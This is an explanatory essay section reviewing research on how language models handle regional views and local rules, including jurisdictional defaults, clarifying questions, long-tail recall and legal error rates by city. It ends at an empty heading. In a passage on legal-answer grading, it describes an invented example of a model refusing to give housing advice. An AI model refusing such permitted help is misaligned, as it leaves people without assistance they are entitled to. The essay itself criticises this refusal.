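*Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) compared six models made in India for Indian users with six global models and found that the Indian models did not reflect Indian views any better. If the views in a model's answers came mainly from its developers, the Indian models should have done better.

Researchers placed each model and country on a map of values based on ten questions from the World Values Survey. With ordinary prompts, every Indian model was farther from India than the United States was. On 94 opinion questions where Indians and Americans differ, three Indian models leaned significantly towards American opinion, and the others were near the middle.

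When asked whether military rule would be a good way to govern their country, 17% of Indians and 63% of Americans chose "very bad". Sarvam-M, an Indian model, gave that answer a probability of 98%, and the American Llama 3.1 gave it 99%. If the models had simply reproduced American survey opinion, these probabilities would be nearer 63%. Post-training may have strengthened the preference for this answer, or the training text may contain more opposition to military rule than there is among the American public.

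Several of the Indian models are foreign models trained further on Indian-language text, so Agarwal and colleagues could compare them with the originals. They used 46 multiple-choice questions about Indian customs and 20 about American ones.

| Original model | Indian version | Correct on India, original → Indian version | Correct on the US, original → Indian version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Gajendra 7B | 57% → 45% | 69% → 59% |
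| Llama 2 7B | Airavata 7B | 57% → 52% | 69% → 70% |
| Gemma 7B | Aryabhatta 8B | 50% → 53% | 82% → 74% |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | Sarvam-M 24B | 81% → 79% | 92% → 87% |

Sarvam-M answered 35% correctly on 29 questions about Indian etiquette that named only the country, compared with 61% for the Mistral model it was built from. For example, Sarvam-M accepted passing salt with the left hand, which the Mistral model correctly judged impolite. In a writing experiment with Indian participants, Sarvam-M suggested celebrating Indian Independence Day with a barbecue, an American custom for the Fourth of July.

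These results fit the view that pretraining is hard to overcome, but they aren't a clear test of it. Much of the instruction data for the Indian models was translated from English, so the later training added an Indian language but little Indian content. The study also compared the Indian models with the chat versions of the originals, although many had been built from the base versions. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from less effective instruction training. The study shows that this kind of regional training did not work, but it did not test training on a large collection of text by Indian writers.

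*Computational Orientalism* (Shahid, 2026) compared how GPT-4 and Falcon3-7B, a model built in Abu Dhabi, portray the Middle East. The study ran 140 English conversations with each model, each four exchanges long. A third model scored the conversations from 0 to 3 on seven patterns that the literary scholar Edward Said criticised in Western writing about the region, such as treating its people as passive. The regional model did worse, averaging 2.18 to GPT-4's 1.73.

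As Shahid acknowledges, the comparison can't isolate the effect of geography. GPT-4 is a much larger model, and small models tend to write in the undifferentiated way that her scale penalises. No independent human coders checked the scores, and an English test can't show how Falcon answers in Arabic. She places more weight on the models' similar scores for treating Western frameworks as universal (2.49 for GPT-4 and 2.58 for Falcon). Similar pretraining text could explain this, but so could similar post-training or a scorer that gives most English political analysis a high mark.

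Shahid also cites a study in which GPT-4 and the Chinese ERNIE Bot each reflected the dominant norms of the country where it was built. She suggests that a developer's location matters only when the training data is largely separate from Western text. But Qwen's preference for China appeared after pretraining, which suggests that location can also have an effect through later training. A developer's location may matter little unless the developer also changes the training text or the answers that training rewards.

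### What each phase can explain

Post-training could add a local fact that the corpus lacks, such as a town's rental inspection rule, but someone would have to write an example containing it, and developers are unlikely to do that for thousands of towns. Rewarding good answers doesn't solve the problem either, because a grader who doesn't know the rule can't tell which answer is correct. If the rule appears in neither phase of training, the model can't recall it, though it might guess correctly from what similar towns do.

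Post-training can do more when a model has learned a fact but doesn't apply it to the right place. A few thousand examples in which the assistant asks "Which state are you in?" could change how it handles the deposit question for every state, without teaching it any state's deadline. Examples that answer "21 days" without asking could instead strengthen the model's tendency to default to California's rule. None of these studies measured which happens.

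The evidence differs by type of judgment. Stereotyped associations form early and mostly survive post-training, at least in small models. Post-training can set or reveal a strong preference between countries, as it did in Qwen, and it greatly increases a model's tendency to follow a user's suggestion. For political opinions, pretraining and post-training lean the same way in the one model with complete data, so their separate contributions remain unknown. It is also unclear where regional models' Western lean comes from.

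Swapping post-training between models, as Itzhak and colleagues did, could help settle where a model's preference for a country comes from. If researchers gave Mistral's base model Alibaba's post-training and it came to favour China as strongly as Qwen does, the post-training would be the source. If it did not, Qwen's pretraining must have contributed. Outsiders can't run this test because the companies have not published the necessary data. They could instead test every saved stage of an open model such as Olmo on the geopolitical scenarios, as Bladon and Bent suggest. This would show when a preference appears, but not whether pretraining had made the model more likely to develop it.

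## What a model assumes when the question names no place

A model that can correctly state the deposit deadlines of California, New York and Texas can still give a tenant the wrong one if she doesn't name her state. Developers usually discard the provenance metadata of training pages, such as the web address and country, and users often leave out their location too. The model then has only the question's wording to indicate a place, as in the weighted average described earlier, so it uses a jurisdictional default, which is the country, state or city whose rules it applies when the user names none.

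### English and Chinese questions about public rules

Even when a question names no place, its language is a clue to which place is meant. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) studied how models use this clue. They wrote 60 short prompts on matters that governments regulate, such as "Minimum wage setting mechanisms" and "Tax filing and payment procedures". They removed all names of countries, statutes and agencies, and a bilingual researcher prepared matching English and Chinese versions. They tested seven models, four from American developers (GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B) and three from Chinese developers (DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3.5 9B).

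Each model answered every prompt in both languages under three conditions, for a total of 2,520 answers. The conditions differed in the system prompt, the standing instruction a model receives before the user's message. One had no system prompt, one asked for a helpful, direct and concise answer, and one told the model to give only its best answer. A bilingual annotator, who didn't know which model wrote each answer, labelled each one by the place whose rules it used. The table combines the results for all seven models.

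| System prompt | Language | US rules | China's rules | Another place's rules | Several places compared | General principles only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | English | 23.6% | 3.6% | 1.2% | 46.2% | 25.5% |
| None | Chinese | 0.9% | 51.0% | 0.3% | 12.4% | 35.5% |
| Helpful | English | 25.2% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 28.1% | 45.2% |
| Helpful | Chinese | 1.4% | 45.2% | 0.3% | 9.5% | 43.5% |
| Single answer | English | 74.5% | 0.7% | 15.9% | 0.5% | 8.3% |
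| Single answer | Chinese | 2.4% | 53.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 42.9% |

Without an instruction to give a single answer, most English answers compared several countries or kept to general principles. Adding that instruction tripled the share that used US rules. In Chinese, it made little difference, because about half of the answers already used China's rules. Among the Chinese developers' models, it lowered that share from 61.7% to 46.1%. A tenant in Buffalo who writes in Chinese therefore runs a considerable risk of getting another country's law, even from a chatbot with no special instructions.

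The developer's country mattered much less than the language. When told to give a single answer in English, the Chinese developers' models used US rules 81.1% of the time, compared with 69.6% for the American developers' models. These results therefore show nothing similar to Qwen's preference for China in geopolitical disputes. All seven models used China's rules more often in Chinese and US rules more often in English, under every system prompt. The strength of this default varied by model, with US rules appearing in 25.0% of GPT-5.4's English answers and 53.9% of Gemini 3 Flash's over the three conditions.

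Wang and Suresh stress that their design can't identify the cause of the pattern. English web text contains a lot about American institutions, and Chinese text may be similarly concentrated on mainland ones, so pretraining could produce the pattern. Post-training by American companies could strengthen the English half. A company that serves a model over the internet can also add hidden instructions about location, but these can't be the whole explanation, because three of the seven models ran on the researchers' own machines and followed the same pattern. Translation is harder to rule out, because the Chinese prompts used simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong, so the script was a clue to the place.

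China is a sensible guess for a question in simplified Chinese, since most people who write that way live there. English is weaker evidence that a user is in the United States. Such guesses can be wrong for immigrants, foreign students and others who live under one country's laws but write in another's language. These users may be the least able to notice the mistake, because they know the local institutions less well.

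The percentages probably don't carry over to ordinary conversations. A prompt such as "Public procurement oversight mechanisms" reads like an encyclopedia heading and invites a general answer, whereas someone who asks about "my landlord" expects one rule. The researchers also used a low temperature of 0.1, so the shares reflect how many topics lean towards the United States or China more than how strongly each one leans. The labels are fairly reliable. A second coder relabelled 150 answers and agreed with the first on 83.3% of them.

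Even a correct guess about the country is not always enough to answer the question. Minimum wages, unemployment insurance and many other matters on the list vary among American states, and the study labeled an answer "US" whether it described federal law or California's.

### Training with the web address attached

If models lose track of where facts apply because developers discard the web address, keeping it should help. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, tested this by training models from scratch on English-language news. They used two versions of the same articles, one with each article's web address, country and continent at the start and one without. The model design and the amount of training text, 41.9 billion tokens, were the same for both.

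The team also built a test, LocalNewsQA, with 1,700 multiple-choice questions that don't name a country and whose right answer differs between two countries. One question asks for the usual name of a two-year kindergarten programme, which is "JK-SK" in Canada and "Pre-K-K" in the United States. GPT-5.4 wrote the candidate questions, software checked them against web sources, and three annotators accepted 46 of the 50 they reviewed. Some questions still hint at the country. The kindergarten question mentions "a province", which points to Canada whichever country the prompt supplies.

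The researchers put each question to a model twice, with a different country in the prompt each time, and checked whether its preference changed accordingly. Let s(a | l) be the average log-probability per token that the model gives to answer a when the prompt names country l. If a₁ is right in country l₁ and a₂ is right in country l₂, the model switches correctly when

s(a₁ | l₁) > s(a₂ | l₁) and s(a₂ | l₂) > s(a₁ | l₂).

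This measure is lenient because it compares only these two answers and ignores the other two options, so a model can pass while ranking a wrong option first.

The three-billion-parameter model trained with metadata switched correctly on 24.13% of the pairs, compared with 21.36% for the one trained without it. The prompt named the country for both models, so the difference comes from training. For the one-billion-parameter models, the rates were 7.78% with metadata and 6.04% without.

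These are low scores. A model that ignored the country would get 0%, and one that chose at random for each prompt would get 25%. In about three quarters of the pairs, naming the country was not enough to make the larger model prefer the right answer both times, though it wasn't choosing at random. It ranked the right answer first among all four options for both countries in 8.8% of pairs.

The gain from metadata is also small, at about 47 more pairs out of 1,700. Because the team trained only one model per setting, some of it could be chance variation between training runs. The test prompts also presented the country in the same layout as the training metadata, which favored the model trained on that layout. The results don't show that the benefit will keep growing with model size. It rose from 1.74 to 2.77 percentage points, but fell from 29% to 13% as a proportion of the starting rate,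 and the two sizes of model received differently worded prompts.

The paper also reports a 9.2-point gain in accuracy on the questions that leave out the country. That is the difference between a model that had metadata in both training and the prompt and one that had it in neither, so it includes the benefit of being told the country.

Most of the benefit seems to come from the prompt. If the prompt names no country, the two versions of a question are identical and no model can switch. When it did name the country, the model trained without metadata reached 21.36%. Ordinary released models of similar size did about as well or somewhat worse when the prompt named the country. The base version of Qwen2.5 3B switched on 25.3% of pairs, and the base version of Llama 3.2 3B on 16.2%. These models learned from far more text, so the comparison shows only that a model can acquire this much of the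 skill without metadata, which may still help.

Articles often reveal their location. Mukherjee and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict an article's country from a model's internal activity. For a model trained without metadata, the classifier was right 52.0% of the time when the model was given only the title. With the web address in front, it was right 89.5% of the time. The address also accounted for most of the improvement in predicting news text, and adding the country and continent changed little. About 43% of the addresses contained a country code. Developers already have the address when they collect a page, so keeping it would add little beyond some extra tokens.

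Metadata can't replace missing text. The team trained more models on three of the four continents in the corpus and tested how well they predicted articles from the fourth. Leaving out any continent made prediction worse, with or without metadata. The effect was smallest for America, possibly because articles from the other continents covered much of the same material. These experiments measured text prediction, not question answering, but the result makes sense for answers too, because a label can help a model sort the facts it has read but can't add facts about a place the corpus left out.

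A country label is too broad for the deposit question, but a web address ending in "texas.gov" would distinguish Texas from New York. Whether a model could learn state or town rules from such addresses is untested, since LocalNewsQA covers only differences between 17 countries.

### Four responses to a missing place

Whatever its training, a model that doesn't know where the tenant lives has four main ways to respond.

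| Response | Example | Effect on a tenant in Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Assume silently | "Your landlord has 21 days." | She gets the wrong deadline and no warning |
| Assume and say so | "In California, it is 21 days. Other states differ." | She knows the figure isn't hers but still lacks her own |
| Compare | "14 days in New York, 21 in California and 30 in Texas." | She can pick out her deadline, though a tenant in Ohio can't |
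| Ask | "Which state is the apartment in?" | She has to reply before she gets an answer |

Of the four, only the silent assumption misleads her. *WILDSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models make it, using 3,077 English questions that people had asked chatbots on subjects such as health, money and law. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the questions, and GPT-5.4 mini graded the answers. An answer fails the test for US defaults if the question indicates no country and the answer presents American agencies, laws or dollar limits as if they applied everywhere. It passes if it clearly labels the information as American or tells the user to check local rules.

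On average, 9.13% of answers failed without web search and 13.13% failed with it. Claude's failure rate roughly doubled with search, from about 10% to 21%, while Gemini's fell from about 14% to 9%. A search for a question that names no place can return American pages, so search may reinforce the default as easily as correct it.

Many of the questions, such as one about foods high in protein, have the same answer everywhere, so a failure rate near 10% doesn't show that silent assumptions are uncommon. Only about 8% of the questions concerned law or the courts. In Wang and Suresh's study, where every topic depended on the country, GPT-5.4 used US rules in a quarter of its English answers. Without search, it failed on only 3% to 5% of WildSEEK's questions. The rules for passing also differ, since an American answer with a caveat passes in WildSEEK. WildSEEK's grading is also uncertain, because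 two human annotators agreed only weakly on this criterion, with a kappa of 0.28 at first and 0.40 after discussion (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

WildSEEK's test also works only at the country level. The answer "In the United States, landlords have 21 days to return a deposit" would pass because it names the country, though it is wrong in both New York and Texas.

Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) propose a stricter standard in *Position*, a paper on how to evaluate legal answers. They call a legal claim warranted if its source exists, supports the claim, applies in the user's jurisdiction and circumstances, is in force on the relevant date, and has the legal status that the answer gives it. "Your landlord has 21 days" has a real and current source in California's statute, but that statute doesn't cover a Texan's tenancy. "California landlords have 21 days" is warranted wherever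 the user lives, though it doesn't answer a Texan's question.

The standard therefore includes a separate grade for how the model responds. A good response can answer, narrow the claim, ask for a missing fact, warn, decline, correct a false premise, or do several of these at once. Taranukhin and Shwartz give the example of a tenant who writes that her landlord won't repair the heat and asks how many days she has to file a claim. They wrote three answers themselves to show how the grading works, so the example isn't evidence of how real models respond.

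The first answer fails because it gives a general deadline of 30 days, and no universal deadline exists. In the second, the model declines to give legal advice about housing. This answer contains no false claim, but it also fails because the model withholds help it could safely give. The third answer passes because the model explains that the deadline depends on the jurisdiction, the lease, the date of notice and the forum, offers to describe the usual steps for requesting repairs, and asks where the tenant lives and when she notified the landlord.

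Refusing to answer hurts people who can't afford a lawyer. The paper cites a 2022 study by the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, finding that low-income Americans got no help or too little for 92% of their civil legal problems. But a false deadline can be worse than no answer, so the proposed scoring gives no credit to a response that states an unsupported deadline as settled law. This ranking also seems right for the deposit question, because a tenant who gets no number will probably look further, while one who gets "21 days" may not.

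Stating the assumption is an attractive compromise because it takes the user almost no effort, but it depends on the model detecting that something is missing. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) tested research agents, systems that search the web and write reports, on requests with details left out. The agents usually went ahead without any sign that they had detected the gap. When they did detect it, they stated an assumption more often than they requested the missing detail. Reports with stated assumptions lost more quality than the others in three of four conditions, perhaps because agents detected mainly the most serious gaps. Stating a wrong assumption warns the reader, but the content still doesn't fit her case.

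### The cost of asking

Models seldom ask for clarification, even when they can recognise that a question is ambiguous. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) found that models often identified ambiguous questions when told to judge whether they were ambiguous, but overwhelmingly answered them directly when simply told to answer. Adding retrieved documents made the models ask even less. A search that finds a page on California's deposit law could therefore make a model less likely to ask which state the tenant lives in.

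Telling a model to ask more often is not enough. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models prompted in this way either asked about every query or asked vague questions that didn't recover the missing fact. They propose rewarding a question during training by how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer:

log P(correct answer | question, reply) − log P(correct answer | question).

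Suppose a model gives "30 days" a probability of 25% before it knows the state and 95% after the tenant replies "Texas". The reward for asking is ln(0.95 / 0.25), or about 1.3. If the model had asked how many bedrooms the apartment has, the probability would not have changed and the reward would have been zero. A second reward depends on whether the query was ambiguous, which discourages the model from asking every user for clarification.

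Every question also takes some of the user's time. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) describes a long-standing approach that sets the improvement a reply brings against the effort of replying. In a simple version, a question is worth asking if

(q − p) × L > c,

where p is the chance that the default answer is right, q is the chance that the answer is right after the reply, L is the loss from a wrong answer, and c is the cost of replying. If 60% of the tenants who ask are Californian, the model knows every state's rule and a wrong deadline costs $500 on average, then asking is worth 0.4 × $500 = $200 per tenant. Typing the name of a state costs far less. The same reasoning says that a model shouldn't ask whether the user prefers "color" or "colour", because a wrong guess does almost no harm.

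Like overall accuracy under greedy decoding, this average can hide which users lose out. If 99% of a service's users lived in California, the value of asking would fall to $5 per user, and a company might drop the question. The remaining 1% would then get the wrong deadline every time. Adding "in California" to the answer would protect most of them and barely inconvenience anyone else.

Asking is also less useful when the model doesn't know the local rule. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that models quickly learned from training when to ask and when to answer, but that their final answers remained much less accurate, even when they chose correctly between the two. For a small town's rental inspection rule, q may be hardly higher than p. If the system can't look the rule up, a model that asks for the town's name and then guesses wastes the tenant's time.

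In programming tasks with a simulated user, *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that performance often levelled off or declined as the number of questions rose. A model trained to ask only relevant questions that users could answer matched GPT-5's success rate while asking an average of 3.0 questions, compared with GPT-5's 5.1. Programming requests differ from legal ones, but in both cases it helps to ask questions that users can answer. Many New Yorkers may not know whether their apartment is rent-stabilised, but nearly every tenant can name her state, so a model could ask for the state first and ask about the type of tenancy only where the deadline depends on it.

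Using the location of the user's phone or computer would avoid the question, but it could give the wrong state for this tenant. If she has just moved from Buffalo to Austin, she would appear to be in Texas, while New York law still governs her old deposit.

A clarifying question can also create unjustified trust. According to *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of how people respond to clarifying questions, users can feel better understood and become more willing to accept an answer that still has problems. A tenant who has told the model that she lives in New York may reasonably assume that its answer now covers everything relevant. If the model hasn't accounted for the type of apartment or the date she left, the exchange has made its mistake more convincing. The final answer should therefore still specify the state, tenancy and date it assumes.

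### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In a post about it, OpenAI writes that models should work to understand the user's goals and clarify assumptions and uncertain details. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, listing the document's rules in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, gives the relevant one as "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate." Neither version mentions a user's country or state, but both apply to the deposit question. A model that followed them would not answer "21 days" without mentioning California.

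The words "when appropriate" leave the model to decide when a missing place matters. This is the hardest decision, and training has to teach the model how to make it. Published intentions also don't reliably predict behaviour. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and conduct the company wants from its models, acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to it.

OpenAI's rule on assumptions and questions is a default that other companies can change. OpenAI says users and developers can override most of the Model Spec, and Mowshowitz lists this rule among the guidelines. A property website could tell its chatbot to give tenants one direct answer and no follow-up questions. Wang and Suresh gave much the same instruction in their single-answer condition, and fewer than 1% of the English answers compared different countries' rules.

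## How accuracy falls for smaller and less documented places

Asking a tenant where she lives helps only if the model knows the rule that applies there. How often a fact appears in the training text is a good predictor of whether a model can recall it. Law firms, newspapers and tenants' groups all repeat California's deposit deadline, but a small town's inspection rule may appear on one page or none. The codes collected for LOCUS suggest that most local ordinances are missing even from specialised legal collections.

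### Recall and the number of documents

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the documents from which a model could have learned the answers to thousands of trivia questions. For a question about the city where Dante was born, they searched the training corpus for documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when about ten documents mentioned both terms, and more than 55% when about 10,000 did. The counts are rough, since 33% of the 300 matched documents that the researchers read contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

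People who could read the relevant text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts are not simply harder. To test for causation, the team trained one model with 4.8 billion parameters on the C4 corpus, and another on a copy of C4 without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Removing the documents greatly reduced accuracy on well-documented facts but made little difference to poorly documented ones, because even the model trained on those documents usually got them wrong. A model of that size could therefore learn almost nothing from a town's only page on rental inspections, even if the page survived crawling and filtering.

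Combining more sources would not have helped much either, because facts that were rare in one corpus were also rare in the others, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97 across five corpora. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the improvement was slow. If the trend continued, BLOOM would need more than 10^18 parameters to match human accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. The paper's introduction gives a figure a thousand times smaller, and both figures are extrapolations far beyond the models tested.

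### Larger and newer models

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, measured the effects of model size and topic frequency together. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and used an automated service to check whether the references were real. Each reference received a score from 0 to 1 for accuracy and relevance. For 16 models of known size, the average score roughly followed

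score = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19),

where P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is a function that converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The number of works is a stand-in for how often the topic appears in training text, which the researchers couldn't inspect. The table gives the scores that the formula predicts for the least and most documented topics.

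| Parameters | Topic with 32 works | Topic with 1.2 million works |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| 70 billion | 0.15 | 0.58 |
| 405 billion | 0.35 | 0.81 |

In this formula, making a model ten times larger has the same effect as multiplying the number of works on a topic by about 1,650. Size therefore helps a lot, but the gap between topics remains. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model tested at 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the second topic. Their published coefficients give about 33 trillion, roughly 20 times the size of DeepSeek's model.

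Part of the gap may come from the task, because a model asked for ten references on climate change can choose the ones it knows best from more than a million works, while ten references on rural dropout prevention are almost a third of everything in the database. The formula explains only 60% of the variation in scores, and it is based on scholarly references, which may follow a different pattern from ordinances.

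Newer models don't seem to store more rare facts than older models of the same size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested models on 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity. Accuracy rose steadily with size across 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, but among 100 open models with known release dates, accuracy at a given size did not improve significantly over time. Better training methods have made small models much better at reasoning, but reasoning can't recover a founding year or a filing fee that the model never stored. Replacing a small model on a town's website with this year's model of the same size will probably add little local knowledge.

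For the largest models, missing knowledge is no longer the main cause of error on facts found in Wikipedia. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 such facts. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply the missing name or date when given the Wikipedia passage leading up to it. They then asked about the same facts in ordinary questions, without the passage. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but couldn't recall 26% to 34% of them when they had to answer immediately. When they could reason first, this fell to 11% or 12%.

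Gemini 3 Pro had more trouble recalling rare facts than popular ones, even when it had stored them. It had stored 94.5% of facts from the least visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited. Without reasoning first, it could recall 63.3% of the stored rare facts and 84.6% of the stored popular ones. Reasoning raised these figures by about 20 and 11 points, respectively.

These results suggest that the first of the three failures can have two causes. If a model gives the wrong rule even when the question names the town, the rule may be missing from its parameters, or it may be stored there but hard to recall. Letting the model reason before answering helps mainly in the second case, although models sometimes infer or guess a fact they hadn't stored. But Wikipedia is among the texts developers are most likely to include in training, so a town's ordinance is much more likely than a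 Wikipedia fact to be missing altogether.

A model can also know only the most familiar part of an obscure subject. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tests models on rare facts that have more than one verified answer in the sources. The three strongest models recalled at least one answer more than 97% of the time. The best open model with more than a trillion parameters recalled every answer for 52.38% of the facts, and models with fewer than 10 billion parameters averaged 5.48%. A test that accepts any one correct answer would miss this gap. Similarly, a model might know a town's general parking rule but miss the exception for one district.

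When a model can't recall a fact, it often supplies a plausible substitute. Smith and colleagues found that Qwen3 8B listed an author named Smith for all 24 topics. *Beyond Questions* (2026) gives the example of the Donald L. Conner House, a little-known historic building. GPT-5.4 named Bruce Goff as its architect and placed it in Norman, Oklahoma, but both claims contradict the reference data. Goff was a famous architect who taught in Norman, so the two errors fit together well enough to convince a reader who doesn't know the house. Claude Opus 4.6 stated only five facts about the house and left out its architect and address, which made its answer less informative but safer.

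### American counties and Vietnamese wards

LocalBench, the most detailed test of local knowledge in the United States, has 14,782 questions about 526 counties (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2026; first published in November 2025). Of these, 6,120 come from census data and similar statistics, 4,662 from local news and 4,000 from local forums on Reddit. OpenAI's o3 model wrote the news and Reddit questions, and a second model filtered them. One example asks which consulting firm a city hired to evaluate its zoning.

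The paper lists 13 models, but two of them are other models on the list with web search added. The table shows most of the results. A language model graded the narrative answers, and its grades matched those of human judges in 96% of 200 cases. A numerical answer counted as correct if it was within 2% of the true value.

| Model | Narrative questions correct | Numerical questions correct | Numerical questions answered |
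|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.8% | 6.2% | 39.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 47.0% | 6.2% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 35.6% | 15.5% | 92.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.2% | 7.5% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 12.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 56.8% | 12.8% | 100% |
| Qwen3 8B | 22.9% | 3.1% | 75.2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 27.5% | 4.0% | 100% |
| Qwen3 32B | 27.7% | 4.9% | 99.1% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 28.0% | 2.2% | 100% |
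| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 27.3% | 6.6% | 77.0% |

The best results were 56.8% on narrative questions and 15.5% on numerical ones, both with search. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had the same numerical accuracy but would affect users differently. If the percentages refer to all the questions, GPT-4o answered about a third of them with a wrong number and declined to answer most of the rest, while GPT-4.1 answered nearly 94% with a wrong number.

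Some of the paper's headline claims don't match its table. The abstract reports that search improved Gemini's accuracy by 13.6 points, but that figure compares Gemini 2.5 Pro with search to Gemini 2.5 Flash without it. Search improved Pro's own score by 4.3 points. The reported gain of 5.3 points for Gemini on numerical questions also comes from comparing Pro with Flash. Pro scored 12.8% on those questions with and without search. Search did lower GPT-4.1's score on narrative questions by the reported 11.4 points, but it more than doubled the model's score on numerical ones.

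Gao and colleagues conclude that these failures suggest "fundamental architectural limitations", meaning that the design of current models is unsuited to local knowledge and that making them larger won't solve the problem. Their main evidence is the Qwen family, where the 235-billion-parameter model did slightly worse on narrative questions than three smaller ones. But those four models are within 0.7 points of one another, and the confidence intervals for the largest and the 30-billion-parameter model almost coincide. Narrative accuracy in this family levels off above 14 billion parameters rather than declines, and the largest Qwen model did best on numerical questions. All the models in the study share the same basic design, so it cannot compare architectures.

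Missing knowledge is a simpler explanation for most of the numerical errors. The questions ask for figures such as the percentage of cropland fertilised in a county in 2022, or the number of mining businesses without employees per 1,000 residents in 2018. Such a figure may appear only in one row of a government table, and few county officials could recall it to within 2%. The poor results of models with search are more surprising, but they reflect a separate failure to find or use a document.

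The headline scores also combine urban, suburban and rural counties, so they don't show whether accuracy falls as counties get smaller. *Is Your Chatbot a Tourist or a Townie?* (Gao and Thebault-Spieker, 2026) used more than 12,000 questions from the same three kinds of source and found that performance depended strongly on which kind a question came from.

LocalBench tested models from 2024 and 2025, and nobody appears to have published LocalBench scores for the models of late 2026. The best evidence on these newer models comes from Vietnam, which merged many of its provinces and wards in 2025. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tests models on these changes. Only 20 of 67 models passed an initial check on the reform, including just one of the 26 open models that the researchers ran themselves. GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 named the correct new province for all 29 provinces that had been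 absorbed into others. When the question mentioned the reform and asked for the new ward, Opus was right 65% of the time, Fable 46% and GPT-6 40%.

The ward figures are lower bounds, because the models left some answers empty (up to 45% in Fable's case). The comparison is still informative because provinces and wards changed in the same reform, so a training cutoff can't easily explain the gap. The province questions also didn't mention the reform, which should have made them harder. The most likely reason for the gap is that far more people write about provinces than about any one ward. Accuracy also falls from federal to municipal questions in CIVI, another test of local knowledge. Newer models have clearly learned a lot about small places, since 65% is a high score for something as obscure as a merged ward, but their knowledge is still less reliable at the lowest level of government.

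### The law in Los Angeles, London and Sydney

*Place Matters* (Curran, Sporne and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on the same 100 legal problems, setting each in Los Angeles, London and Sydney in turn. The problems came from a Reddit forum for legal advice, with clues to the original location removed, and were divided equally among housing, employment, family law, and crime and traffic. The models were the late-2024 versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

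Each model had to answer the question, cite a specific provision of law and summarise it. The researchers sampled ten responses to every question and kept the most frequent one, for a total of 900. Two of the researchers, both qualified lawyers, then looked up each provision and compared it with the summary.

| City | Summaries with any error | Summaries with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 45% | 24% |
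| London | 55% | 37% |
| Sydney | 61% | 46% |

These percentages include 86 responses in which the model cited no law and so could not get one wrong. Leaving them out raises the error rates to 50%, 61% and 68% and slightly widens the gap between Los Angeles and Sydney.

An error in this study doesn't always mean that the user received bad advice. On the deposit question for Los Angeles, the model correctly gave the deadline as 21 days but cited subsection (g)(1) of the statute instead of (h)(1), so the lawyers recorded a minor error. The rates of major errors better show how often the models misrepresented the law, and they differ more between cities.

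Housing questions had the highest error rates of the four subjects, at 55% in Los Angeles, 61% in London and 79% in Sydney. The models cited Australia's Fair Work Act, a federal employment law, 33 times and made errors in 39% of those responses. They cited the Residential Tenancies Act of New South Wales, which includes Sydney, 32 times and never summarised it fully correctly. Curran and colleagues suggest that web pages mention the federal law more often because it covers the whole country. But they had no access to the training data, and the two laws also differ in subject and wording.

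Population alone can't explain the results. Much of the law cited for London applies throughout England and Wales, which have more people than California's 39 million, yet the models did better on Los Angeles. One reason may be that California puts much of its law into a few large codes, which may be easier for models to recall because so many pages cite each one. The models cited 37 different laws for Los Angeles, 62 for Sydney and 78 for London. The problems may also have favoured Los Angeles, since at least some came from Americans and removing local terms doesn't remove every difference in the kind of dispute. All three cities are large and English-speaking, so the study doesn't show how much worse the models would do on a small town.

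Across the ten samples, the more often a model repeated the same response word for word, the less often that response contained an error. The rank correlation was −0.89 for the three models combined. For GPT-4o it was weaker, at −0.60, and not statistically significant. A service could use disagreement among samples to decide when to look up the law or refer the user to a lawyer.

Checking whether a model's repeated answers agree is much less useful for detecting when it assumes a jurisdiction by default. If a model always assumes California, a Texan who hasn't named her state will get "21 days" ten times out of ten, and the check would treat that wrong deadline as especially reliable.

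### Voting rules in American states

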